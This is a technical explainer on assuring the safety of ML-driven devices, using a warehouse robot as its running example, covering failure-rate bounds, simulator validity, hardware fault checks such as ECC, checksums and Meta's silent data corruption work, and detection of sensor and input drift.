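This gives a rough estimate with a thousandth of the work. A related method, called splitting, saves the simulation's state whenever the robot gets closer to an accident and runs many copies from that point.

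Both methods still need real data. The figure of one trip in 10,000 has to come from watching people in warehouses, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) takes such frequencies from recordings of human drivers. Its model combines how often a situation requires braking, how often the car's perception overlooks it, and how often an overlooked hazard resolves itself. All three are common enough to measure, even when accidents are too rare.

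### Thirty million hours without a failure

Designers often want to use a long run without failures as evidence that the device is safe. If failures occur randomly at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

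To support a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, the robot therefore needs 30 million hours without a failure. If it fails once, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the requirement becomes 47 million hours. By similar arithmetic, ten collision-free runs of Synergistic Simplex in a driving simulator could not rule out a collision rate of 25%.

According to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), the RAND Corporation found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That distance corresponds to a rate of at most about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (3 divided by 275 million). Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

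One real robot would take over 3,400 years to complete 30 million hours of operation. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, could do it in 125 days. This speed is the main attraction of simulation, but the simulated hours count only if the simulator is valid.

Suppose the simulator reproduces a share $c$ of the failures that would happen in reality. The bound on the real failure rate is then $3/(cn)$. If $c$ is one half, the designers need 60 million simulated hours, and if $c$ is zero, no amount of simulation helps. They can't learn $c$ from the simulator itself. Only real operation can provide a bound on the rate of failures that the simulator can't produce, and 10,000 real hours without such a failure would give a bound of $3\times10^{-4}$ per hour, 3,000 times the target.

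### Comparing simulated and real tests

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which are false alarms. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) observed both kinds of error with a small model car.

The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks. One driving system used a neural network that turned camera pictures directly into steering commands. The other found obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them using conventional algorithms. The researchers ran both systems on the real track and entirely in software. They also tried a real car that received simulated sensor data, and a "mixed-reality" version that added virtual objects to the car's real sensor data. On an easy course, nothing failed in any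 version. The harder course and a second room gave these failures:

| | Real track | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

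On the harder course, a camera network failed in the software simulation but worked in real runs. A lidar system that passed in simulation failed half of its real runs. In the second room, the camera network passed in simulation but failed every real run. There were few runs, and the lidar system's four real failures, compared with none in simulation, could still be due to chance. But when the researchers gave that system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight real runs, so the failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

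The simulated car's left turns also had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's, while its right turns were much closer. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated using right turns. Putting a real car in the loop removed this error but not the errors in the simulated images, which mattered more. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every case, but it needs a real vehicle, a tracking system and an empty room.

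To test whether violations found in simulation also occur in reality, Tian and colleagues chose five kinds of sensor fault that had caused many of them and recreated these faults on a full-size vehicle by covering part of the lens, tilting the lidar or shining a bright light at the sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. On average, between 60% (for a covered lens) and 92% (for the bright light) of the violations recurred, so false alarms were a minority. The experiment could not measure how many real failures the simulator had missed, and missed failures matter more for safety than false alarms.

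Even an inaccurate simulator can be useful if it is wrong in a consistent way. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it to make a limited number of real tests go further. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps an average distance of 1.20 metres from people in 100 real trips. In simulations of the same trips, the average is 1.10 metres, and in 1,000 other simulated trips it is 1.00 metre. The simulated robot consistently gets 10 cm too close, but the comparison also suggests that the 100 trips were 10 cm easier than usual. The corrected estimate of the real average is 1.10 metres:

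$$1.20 + (1.00 - 1.10) = 1.10$$

The full method applies only part of the correction when simulated and real results are less closely related. With $n$ real trips, $k$ additional simulated ones and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two kinds of result, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

NVIDIA's simulator predicted how close cars at intersections would come to another vehicle with a correlation of 0.995, where 1 would be perfect. Combining the simulator with 138 real tests gave an estimate as precise as 807 real tests alone. For a walking robot's ability to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real tests needed until the researchers trained a model to correct its results.

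The method covers averages, and the researchers say that rare failures need separate treatment. A simulator might predict the robot's average distance from people almost perfectly and still never produce the one trip on which the robot fails to detect someone.

Few studies provide evidence on all of these points. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covered 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A designer who reads that a simulator produces realistic images still needs to check whether the robot passes and fails the same tests in simulation as in reality.

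### Simulators that are themselves learned

A learned world model is a neural network that generates a robot's next camera images from its current ones and its movements. It saves engineers from building every shelf and jacket by hand, but the simulator has the same weakness as the detector, because nobody can fully specify what it should do. Researchers have mostly tested world models on robot arms, by comparing the success rates of different policies (the trained models that control the arm).

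Video-based simulators can be good at ranking robot policies. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a version of the company's video generator with more than 1,600 real trials, and the simulator ranked eight policies in the right order. In *PlayWorld* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88 across 18 policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 across six. The last test was easier because the model was given the movements each policy had already chosen, so the policies never had to react to generated images. These comparisons take a modest amount of computing time. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a real-world comparison of eight policies in 100 hours on a data-centre GPU.

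The success rates themselves are less reliable. DeepMind's simulator gave rates that were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that its model gave rates that were slightly too high, so designers can't apply one standard correction. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that some models show the robot completing a task after it has failed to grasp the object. Extra training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7 points may not matter when comparing two policies, but it is far too large to support a claimed failure rate of one in ten million.

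Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models get the failures right in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator, which they treated as the truth. They ran the simulator twice to measure ordinary variation. Success rates from its two runs had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for the best world model. For the stage of the task at which each policy failed, the figures were 0.90 and 0.10.

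The researchers then looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less successful. In 95% of the comparisons, the world models understated the drop in success. One policy picked up a bottle every time when it lay at one angle, but never after it was turned a further 20 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted that the turn would help, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A similar error could hide the point at which an aisle becomes too dark for the warehouse robot.

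Learned simulators are useful for suggesting failures that engineers can then check. A DeepMind team edited images of scenes to add hazards and simulated how a robot policy would respond. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scene with props.

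## How are faults in the chip itself detected during use?

Simulation can show how a hardware fault would affect the warehouse robot, but it can't predict which robot will develop one. Designers therefore build in checks that run for as long as the robot is in service. These checks detect only hardware faults, not model errors.

### Checks on memory, software and logic

Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect stored data. They build on the parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a word even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. ECC memory stores several parity bits, each covering a different group of data bits. Each data bit belongs to a unique combination of groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit and the memory can flip it back.

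The most common error-correcting codes correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes are ineffective against three or more flips. They also can't detect a mistake in a calculation. If a faulty multiplier returns 54 for 7 × 8, the memory stores 54 with valid check bits.

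ECC needs extra memory, and some embedded boards don't have it. Baradaran and Baradaran (2025) protect a network's weights without extra memory by replacing the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit (*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*). The network loses almost no accuracy, because the lowest bit hardly affects the weight's value. They report that this made the weights up to 1,000 times more robust to bit flips, although parity doesn't detect two flips in the same weight.

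A watchdog timer detects software that has crashed or stalled, but not software that gives wrong answers.

A self-test feeds known inputs through the chip and compares the outputs with stored ones. At start-up, the chip can test its memory by writing patterns and reading them back, and test its logic by loading values directly into the circuits. During operation, it can test one core while the others keep working. The blog Computer Architecture Today describes one such technique, CASP, as causing no downtime visible to the user.

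Self-tests find only faults that are present during the test and that the test inputs trigger. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, counted the faults that factory-style tests missed in a simulated floating-point unit, the circuit that does arithmetic on fractional numbers. The tests missed 430 of 71,692 possible stuck-at faults and 2,658 of 67,969 delay faults. Delay faults are harder to find because the circuit still produces the right value, but too late. Some appear only at certain temperatures and voltages, so a robot that passes its self-test on a cold morning could still make errors that afternoon.

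### Voltage, heat and ageing

Circuits slow down as they age and when the supply voltage dips. Voltage and temperature sensors detect the conditions that cause faults, so the chip can reduce its clock speed or shut down in time, but they don't detect wrong answers.

Timing sensors measure how close the circuits are to failing. In a chip running at 1 GHz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to pass through a chain of logic gates before the next clock tick. A chain that takes 920 picoseconds when new has 80 to spare. If ageing slows it by 5%, it has 34 to spare. If ageing slows it by 10%, the signal arrives 12 picoseconds late and the chip may store the wrong value.

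A canary circuit is a replica of a slow path that designers make slightly slower, so that it fails first. If the replica takes 960 picoseconds when new, a 5% slowdown from ageing brings it to 1,008, and it fails. This failure gives a warning while the real path still works.

This works only if the replica ages at the same rate as the real path. Suppose the real path runs through a hot, heavily used part of the GPU and slows by 10%, while the replica sits in a cooler corner and slows by 3%. The replica takes 989 picoseconds and passes, but the real path takes 1,012 and fails. A local voltage dip or small manufacturing differences across the chip can have the same effect.

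In Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Why Chips Fail, And What To Do About It*, Noam Brousard of proteanTecs argued for measuring the timing margin on the real logic paths that limit a chip's speed. The reasoning is sound, though his company sells such monitors and he gave no measurements. A chip also has far too many paths to monitor them all, and a path gives no reading when the software isn't using it.

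Ageing is a particular concern in vehicles. Steve Pateras of Synopsys, another supplier of monitors, told the panel that ten days above 110°F (43°C) in Phoenix had a "huge effect" on the life of chips, but didn't give a figure. He also said that the car standard ISO 26262 was changing to allow monitoring instead of some redundancy. That makes sense for wear, which usually has warning signs, but less sense for a particle strike, which has none.

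### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous hardware faults that the built-in checks detect. Engineers weight each fault by how often it occurs:

$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{\text{rate of dangerous faults that the checks detect}}{\text{rate of all dangerous faults}}$$

Suppose the robot's chip has 100 dangerous faults per billion hours of operation, divided as follows:

| Part of the chip | Dangerous faults per billion hours | Share detected | Undetected per billion hours |
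| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 60 | 99% | 0.6 |
| Processing logic | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Clocks and power | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Whole chip | 100 | 86.4% | 13.6 |

Most faults occur in the memory, but most undetected faults are in the logic. A memory code that detected 99.9% of the faults there would raise total coverage only to 86.9%. Detecting 90% of logic faults instead of 60% would raise total coverage to 95.4%.

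The result is only as reliable as the list of faults used to calculate it, because a defect missing from the list is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. How quickly a fault is detected also matters. A nightly self-test may eventually find a broken multiplier, but the robot could have driven around with it all day.

### Silent data corruption at Meta

The best evidence on defects that get past the checks comes from data centres. Meta reported in 2025 that silent data corruption affected about one device in a thousand. By comparison, engineers had reduced bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays to about one per million devices.

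*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the company, describes a processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. Such a chip may get almost everything right. It might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but 3 by 4 incorrectly, or fail only at a certain voltage or temperature. The fault can also develop late, as on one device where the engineers ran the same calculation every day and it began to fail only after six months.

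Meta uses three detection methods:

| Method | How it works | Speed | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleetscanner | Tests servers while they are out of service for maintenance | Whole fleet every 45 to 60 days | A new fault can go unnoticed for weeks |
| Ripple | Runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds beside live work | Whole fleet in days | Leaves no time for long tests and can slow the live work |
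| Hardware Sentinel | Looks for processor cores whose programs raise unusual exceptions (software errors) | Needs no test time | Has nothing to analyse if a wrong result raises no exception |

Dixit and colleagues compared Meta's Ripple, which is unrelated to the GPU scheduler of the same name, with Fleetscanner on one family of processor defects. Of the defects detected, both methods could find 70%, only Fleetscanner found 23%, and only Ripple found 7%. The defects that only Ripple found appeared only when the processor switched frequently between tests and ordinary work. Ripple took about 15 days to find the shared 70%, while Fleetscanner took about six months, though it was faster by 2025.

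In its account, Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41% but doesn't explain what that figure measures. All these percentages also exclude defects that no method has found.

A robot maker could use some of these methods. The warehouse robot could run long tests while it charges and very short ones between pictures. Comparing software exceptions would work best across a large fleet that reports to one place.

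### Evidence from embedded devices

Meta's rate of one in a thousand may not apply to robots or cars, because its servers run heavy workloads around the clock and chips for cars go through stricter factory tests. According to Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to zero in automotive ones. But Meta's rate equals 1,000 per million, ten times the commercial target, so these targets are weak evidence of the real rates. No car or robot maker appears to have published a comparable figure.

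Researchers have put embedded chips in particle beams. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues tested six vision transformers, a common type of image network, on Google's small Coral chip. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, from ISIS, the laboratory that ran the neutron beam, equates the exposure to more than 258 billion years at the natural level in New York City. The failure rate depended much more on the number of attention heads (a network's main computing blocks) than on their size. The choice of network can therefore affect how often hardware faults cause failures.

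Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, recorded what the usual checks reported during a failure. They aimed protons at an embedded board while it classified ten small pictures in random order, in blocks of 100. The board's main memory had no error-correcting code (ECC). The board stopped working seven times, and recovery ranged from restarting a program to switching the power off and on. Twice it kept running but gave wrong answers.

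In the longer of those two events, the board made 61 correct classifications and then output "bird" 39 times in a row, though none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program was still running and producing results at the normal speed, and the system log, power readings and a small memory test were all normal. The fault lasted until the researchers reloaded the accelerator, as they did after every block, so it might otherwise have continued.

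The warehouse robot would travel almost 6 metres in the 3.9 seconds it takes to process 39 pictures. A watchdog wouldn't stop it, because every answer would arrive on time. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the answers. For instance, the robot could process a stored picture of a person once a second and stop if the detector failed to find the person. That would expose a detector stuck on one answer within about 1.5 metres of travel, but it could miss a fault that affects only certain pictures.

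The beam tests can't replace Meta's figure because they show how a chip behaves after a particle strike, and most of Meta's cases came from defects in the silicon.

### Limiting values to a plausible range

Other checks examine the network's intermediate values. The simplest compares these values with their normal range. A flipped exponent bit, for example, can produce a number far outside that range.

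Angione and colleagues tested this in simulation with two small image networks, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. They first ran the networks without faults on 10,000 pictures and recorded the largest value the first layer produced, which was 9.03 for ResNet-20. They then flipped single bits in the first layer's weights and raised an alarm whenever a value exceeded that maximum.

| Per 10,000 runs with a fault | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 |
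| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault changed the network's answer | 252 | 229 |
| Of these, check raised an alarm | 243 | 225 |
| Of these, check missed the fault | 9 | 4 |
| Alarm for a fault that did not change the answer | 42 | 22 |

More than 97% of the faults had no effect on the answer, and the check caught at least 96% of those that did. The check added almost no computation. After an alarm, the chip reruns the calculation. If the second run passes the check, the fault was probably temporary.

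The experiment's conditions favored the method, however. The networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one flipped bit can make a value enormous. Many embedded chips use 8-bit integers instead, which leave less room for such large values. Every fault in the experiment was a single bit flip in the first layer. Checking values against a maximum also can't catch one that a fault has set to zero, which is one of the kinds of corruption that Tung and colleagues measured.

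Designers can also clip excessive values to the limit instead of raising an alarm, so the robot doesn't lose time on a second run. But *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) notes that clipping can alter legitimate values and usually needs careful tuning for each type of network. An unusually bright reflection in the aisle, for example, might legitimately produce a large value. Still, *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* reports that a tuned correction of this general kind fixed 90.7% of critical failures in vision transformers, with as little as 5.61% extra running time.

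Checks for unusual values work less well when a fault corrupts only a few numbers. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this while training two small language models on data-centre GPUs. They recalculated one part of each model and monitored the rest for unusual changes in size. When a fault corrupted 10 values, the checks detected 43% of cases in one model and 41% in the other. The figures rose to 84% and 69% with 1,000 corrupted values, and to 86% and 78% with 100,000. All the missed faults were in the monitored parts, since recalculation caught every fault in the part it covered.

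### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify the result without repeating the whole calculation. Take this product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The chip adds up the columns of the first matrix, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by the second matrix:

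$$4\times5+6\times7=62 \qquad 4\times6+6\times8=72$$

The columns of the answer must therefore add up to 62 and 72, and they do, because 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, the rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the answer must add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the second row to 101 instead of 93. Both totals are 8 too high, so the chip can find the wrong number where that row and column cross and subtract 8 from it. But some errors cancel out. For example, if a fault adds 1 to the 19 and the 50 and subtracts 1 from the 22 and the 43, every row and column still has the right total.

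For large matrices, the extra arithmetic is small. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and predicting the column sums takes another million. The chip also has to add up the entries and move more data, so the total overhead is more than those extra million multiplications.

The column check misses a weight that was corrupted in memory before the calculation started, because the chip computes the expected sum from the same corrupted weight. Suppose the second matrix holds the weights and its 8 becomes 9. The answer's second column becomes 24 and 54, which add up to 78. The expected sum is also 78, so the check passes. The chip can detect the fault if the designers stored the weights' correct row sums, 11 and 15, before the robot left the factory. Using those sums, it calculates that the answer's rows should add up to 41 and 93, but they now add up to 43 and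 97.

With whole numbers, the two totals must match exactly. Floating-point arithmetic involves rounding, so the check has to allow a small difference and can miss small errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a whole-number checksum on a data-centre GPU. The checksum detected all 60 injected faults, repaired 59 exactly and triggered a recalculation for the other. A different checksum detected none of the errors in ten trials where they were confined to a single row.

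Checksums cover only the matrix arithmetic. Altenbernd and colleagues note that they don't extend easily to a network's non-linear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero. They also describe an earlier study that tried checksums on servers with real defects and mostly failed to detect the corruption, apparently because the faults lay outside the matrix units. The 60 out of 60 result may therefore overstate how well checksums catch real defects, since the researchers in that experiment chose to inject their faults into the matrix unit.

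### Protecting the most vulnerable parts

Protecting every part of a chip equally takes a lot of resources, so designers look for the parts where a fault does the most damage. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* found that in an 8-bit accelerator these were the 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running totals. They store larger numbers than the other registers and keep them for longer. In the worst case, a bit flip in an accumulator changed the classification about 25% of the time in a simple digit-reading network, but only 2.5% of the time in a better one. For a harder set of images the figure reached 30%, probably because the network's classifications were less confident even without a fault.

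To protect a network from faults, *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into each layer to find the sensitive ones, then uses the results to decide how to divide the network between two different accelerators. Across five image networks with simulated faults, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.81 percentage points compared with a division that ignored faults. It took 2.38% more time and used 3.34% more energy.

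In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) protected each part of a small vision accelerator for satellites differently. Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect its connection to memory. The controller is small but critical, so they triplicated it. The arithmetic circuits can share the work or, in a safer mode, do every calculation twice and repeat it if the results differ.

Each test simulated 100,000 random faults. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result from the layer under test, compared with about 0.20% to 0.25% with protection. These figures aren't comparable with those of Angione and colleagues, because a wrong number in one layer often leaves the network's final answer unchanged.

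The protection added 15% to the accelerator's area, and the safer mode cut its speed by 48%. A small network that checks whether a picture contains a person took 5.2 milliseconds instead of 2.9. The warehouse robot has 100 milliseconds per picture, so a network of that size would still finish in time, though a full person detector would take much longer.

In the tests, faults in the unprotected controller mostly made the accelerator skip part of the calculation and finish with a wrong result. A watchdog would not catch this, so the controller needed its own protection. Most of the remaining failures in the protected version came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits.

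## How can a device tell that its sensors or surroundings have drifted?

To detect drift in its sensors or surroundings, a device has to monitor the data from its sensors as well as its circuits. A warehouse robot's chip can pass every check for hardware faults while dust builds up on the camera lens or the warehouse switches to dimmer lamps. The network still computes correctly, but the pictures no longer resemble the ones its designers tested it on.

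### Four kinds of change

| Change | In the warehouse robot | Detectable without knowing the right answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor drift | A knock tilts the camera by one degree | Often, by comparing the camera with another sensor |
| Different mix of inputs | A new night shift brings more dim pictures | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| Different right answers | A new rule says the robot must also stop for people on forklifts, whom its training labels told it to ignore | Only if the inputs change too |
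| Single unusual input | A worker carries a large mirror down the aisle | Sometimes |

Statisticians write the mix of inputs as $P(X)$ and the relation between an input and its right answer as $P(Y \mid X)$. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a change in $P(X)$ is usually called virtual drift and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is usually called real drift.

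No monitor that uses only pictures can detect the forklift rule. Any number $T(X)$ it calculates depends only on the picture $X$, so if the mix of pictures stays the same, the mix of numbers does too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls this a mathematical boundary rather than an engineering shortcoming. If the warehouse also buys more forklifts, the monitor may raise an alarm, but the cause will be the extra forklifts in the pictures, not the rule.

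A device in use rarely has the correct answers to check its model's outputs against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes changes in a model's inputs and outputs as the usual substitutes for measuring its accuracy.

Sensor drift can change either $P(X)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$. Dust darkens a camera's pictures, which changes the mix of inputs, $P(X)$. If the camera tilts, its pictures still look normal, but the same position in the picture now corresponds to a different distance, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$.

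*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes a real example of drift, from a low-cost air-quality sensor that stood beside an accurate analyser on an Italian road for 13 months. The researchers trained models on data up to the end of November to estimate carbon monoxide from the sensor's signals, then tested them on winter data. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so a simple range check would have flagged few of them. But the cold and the sensor's ageing had changed how its signals related to the carbon monoxide level, and the models' typical error doubled.

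### Comparing recent data with old data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same source. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, $F(b)$ is the share of pictures with a brightness of at most $b$. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

$$D = \max_b \left|F_{\text{old}}(b) - F_{\text{new}}(b)\right|$$

With $n$ old pictures and $m$ new ones, all independent, the gap exceeds the following limit only about 5% of the time if nothing has changed:

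$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

For 1,000 pictures in each set, the limit on the gap is 0.061. If 30% of the old pictures and 42% of the new ones are darker than some level, the gap is at least 0.12, so the robot raises an alarm.

The result depends heavily on how the designers choose the pictures. A thousand consecutive pictures cover only 100 seconds, perhaps all taken in one dark corner, so the new sample should come from the whole day. With 100,000 pictures in each set, the limit falls to 0.006, and the test will flag changes too small to matter.

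Even a large change in a model's inputs may be harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model may perform better because their risk is easier to predict. However, a shift towards patients older than those in its training data could be dangerous.

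*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared several drift detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples. In most streams, either the inputs or the rule that determines the right answer changed halfway through, and in some nothing changed. The table shows four of the detectors, with delay measured as the number of examples between the change and the alarm.

| Detector | What it needs | Runs with false alarms | Changes missed | Delay |
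| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page–Hinkley | The model's errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| ADWIN | The model's errors | 18% | 60% of gradual-looking "SEA" rule changes | 56–5,320 |
| D3 | Inputs only | 0% | All changes of rule | 1,000 |
| Oda's detector | Inputs and right answers | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

In the SEA streams, a threshold in the rule moves, so the right answer changes for only some inputs and the model's error rate rises modestly. Page–Hinkley found most of these changes at its normal setting. When Oda made it strict enough to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams, it missed all of the changes.

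Oda's detector trains two classifiers to tell old examples from new ones. One receives only the inputs, and the other also receives the correct answers. If the second classifier does better, the relation between input and answer has changed. Knowing this helps engineers decide whether to retrain. In one test where only the inputs had changed, retraining with 2,000 labelled examples raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

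The detector is slow if labels are scarce. In a test of late labels, it took 1,300 examples to notice a changed rule even when every label arrived immediately, and delaying the labels by 1,000 examples added exactly 1,000 to that. If warehouse staff label 100 of the robot's pictures a day, labeling 1,300 takes 13 days. The test streams were also much simpler than warehouse video.

### Cross-checking sensors

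A second sensor can provide an approximate right answer for the first. Suppose the robot measures its distance from a shelf once an hour with both camera and lidar. The difference $x_t$ normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the differences after subtracting a small allowance $k$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

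The device subtracts an allowance $k$ from each difference, adds the result to a running total $S_t$, and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. With $k = 1$ cm, differences of 2, 3, 1 and 2 cm give totals of 1, 3, 3 and 4 cm. Random differences mostly cancel out, but a steady drift accumulates. A second total catches drift in the opposite direction.

If a knock makes the camera read 2 cm too far on average, a cumulative detector with $h = 10$ cm detects the shift after about 10 hours. An alarm triggered by any single difference above 6 cm would take about 44 hours. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the cumulative detector raises a false alarm about once in 39 days. Lowering $h$ to 8 cm cuts the delay to about 8 hours but causes a false alarm every two weeks. Designers usually set a tolerable rate of false alarms and then minimise the delay, as *Clinical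 artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends for hospital models.

Hospitals can also apply this method to a model's outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes cumulative sums that track whether chest X-ray models report a finding more or less often than expected, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The robot could similarly track how many people it detects per hour, though a quiet week would lower the count much as a failing detector would.

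A marker at a known distance from the charging station would show which of two disagreeing sensors has drifted. Comparing the sensors with each other fails if both drift together, for example because the same dust covers them.

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from an investigation by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, that may involve this software. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's driver-assistance system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

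The regulator has not reached a final conclusion. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the inquiry has moved to the stage required before a recall, and the regulator was still requesting information from Tesla in July. Nothing published so far shows that radar would have prevented the crashes. But the system often lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and a radar that still registered the vehicle would have given the software evidence that the camera data was unreliable.

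### Scoring a single picture

Drift tests need many pictures, but the worker with the mirror may appear in only a few. The robot therefore also needs a score for each picture. The easiest one to obtain is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "person" scores 4 and "no person" scores 1, the confidence in "person" is 95%. The formula only compares the classes with each other, so a strange picture with scores of −6 and −9 also gets 95%, even though it matches neither class well.

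Another method uses the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. Designers record their average $\mu$ over the training pictures and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new picture with features $z$ is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and both are 2 above average. The first is one standard deviation above average and the second is four, so the distance is $\sqrt{1+16}$, or about 4.1.

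A large distance suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, but the detector's answer may still be right. For example, the detector may easily find a worker in a bright costume it has never seen. It may also miss a worker crouching in a dim aisle, because the picture resembles the many empty dim aisles in its training data. The distance is then small, and the confidence in "no person" is high.

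*Vmem-φ* (2026) tested six families of simulated damage to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The network's internal activity clearly distinguished several of the faults from normal operation but gave little useful evidence of others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range that should contain the right answer. Suppose the robot estimates a person's distance from a picture, and its designers have 99 calibration pictures with measured distances. Let $s_i$ be the size of the error on picture $i$. For a new estimate $\hat{y}$, the method gives each possible distance $y$ a p-value:

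$$p(y) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge |y-\hat{y}|\}|}{n+1}$$

The range includes every distance with a p-value above a chosen $\alpha$. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it extends on both sides of the estimate by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 20 cm and the estimate is 2 metres, the range is 1.8 to 2.2 metres. On average, at least 90% of such ranges contain the true distance, however inaccurate the network is.

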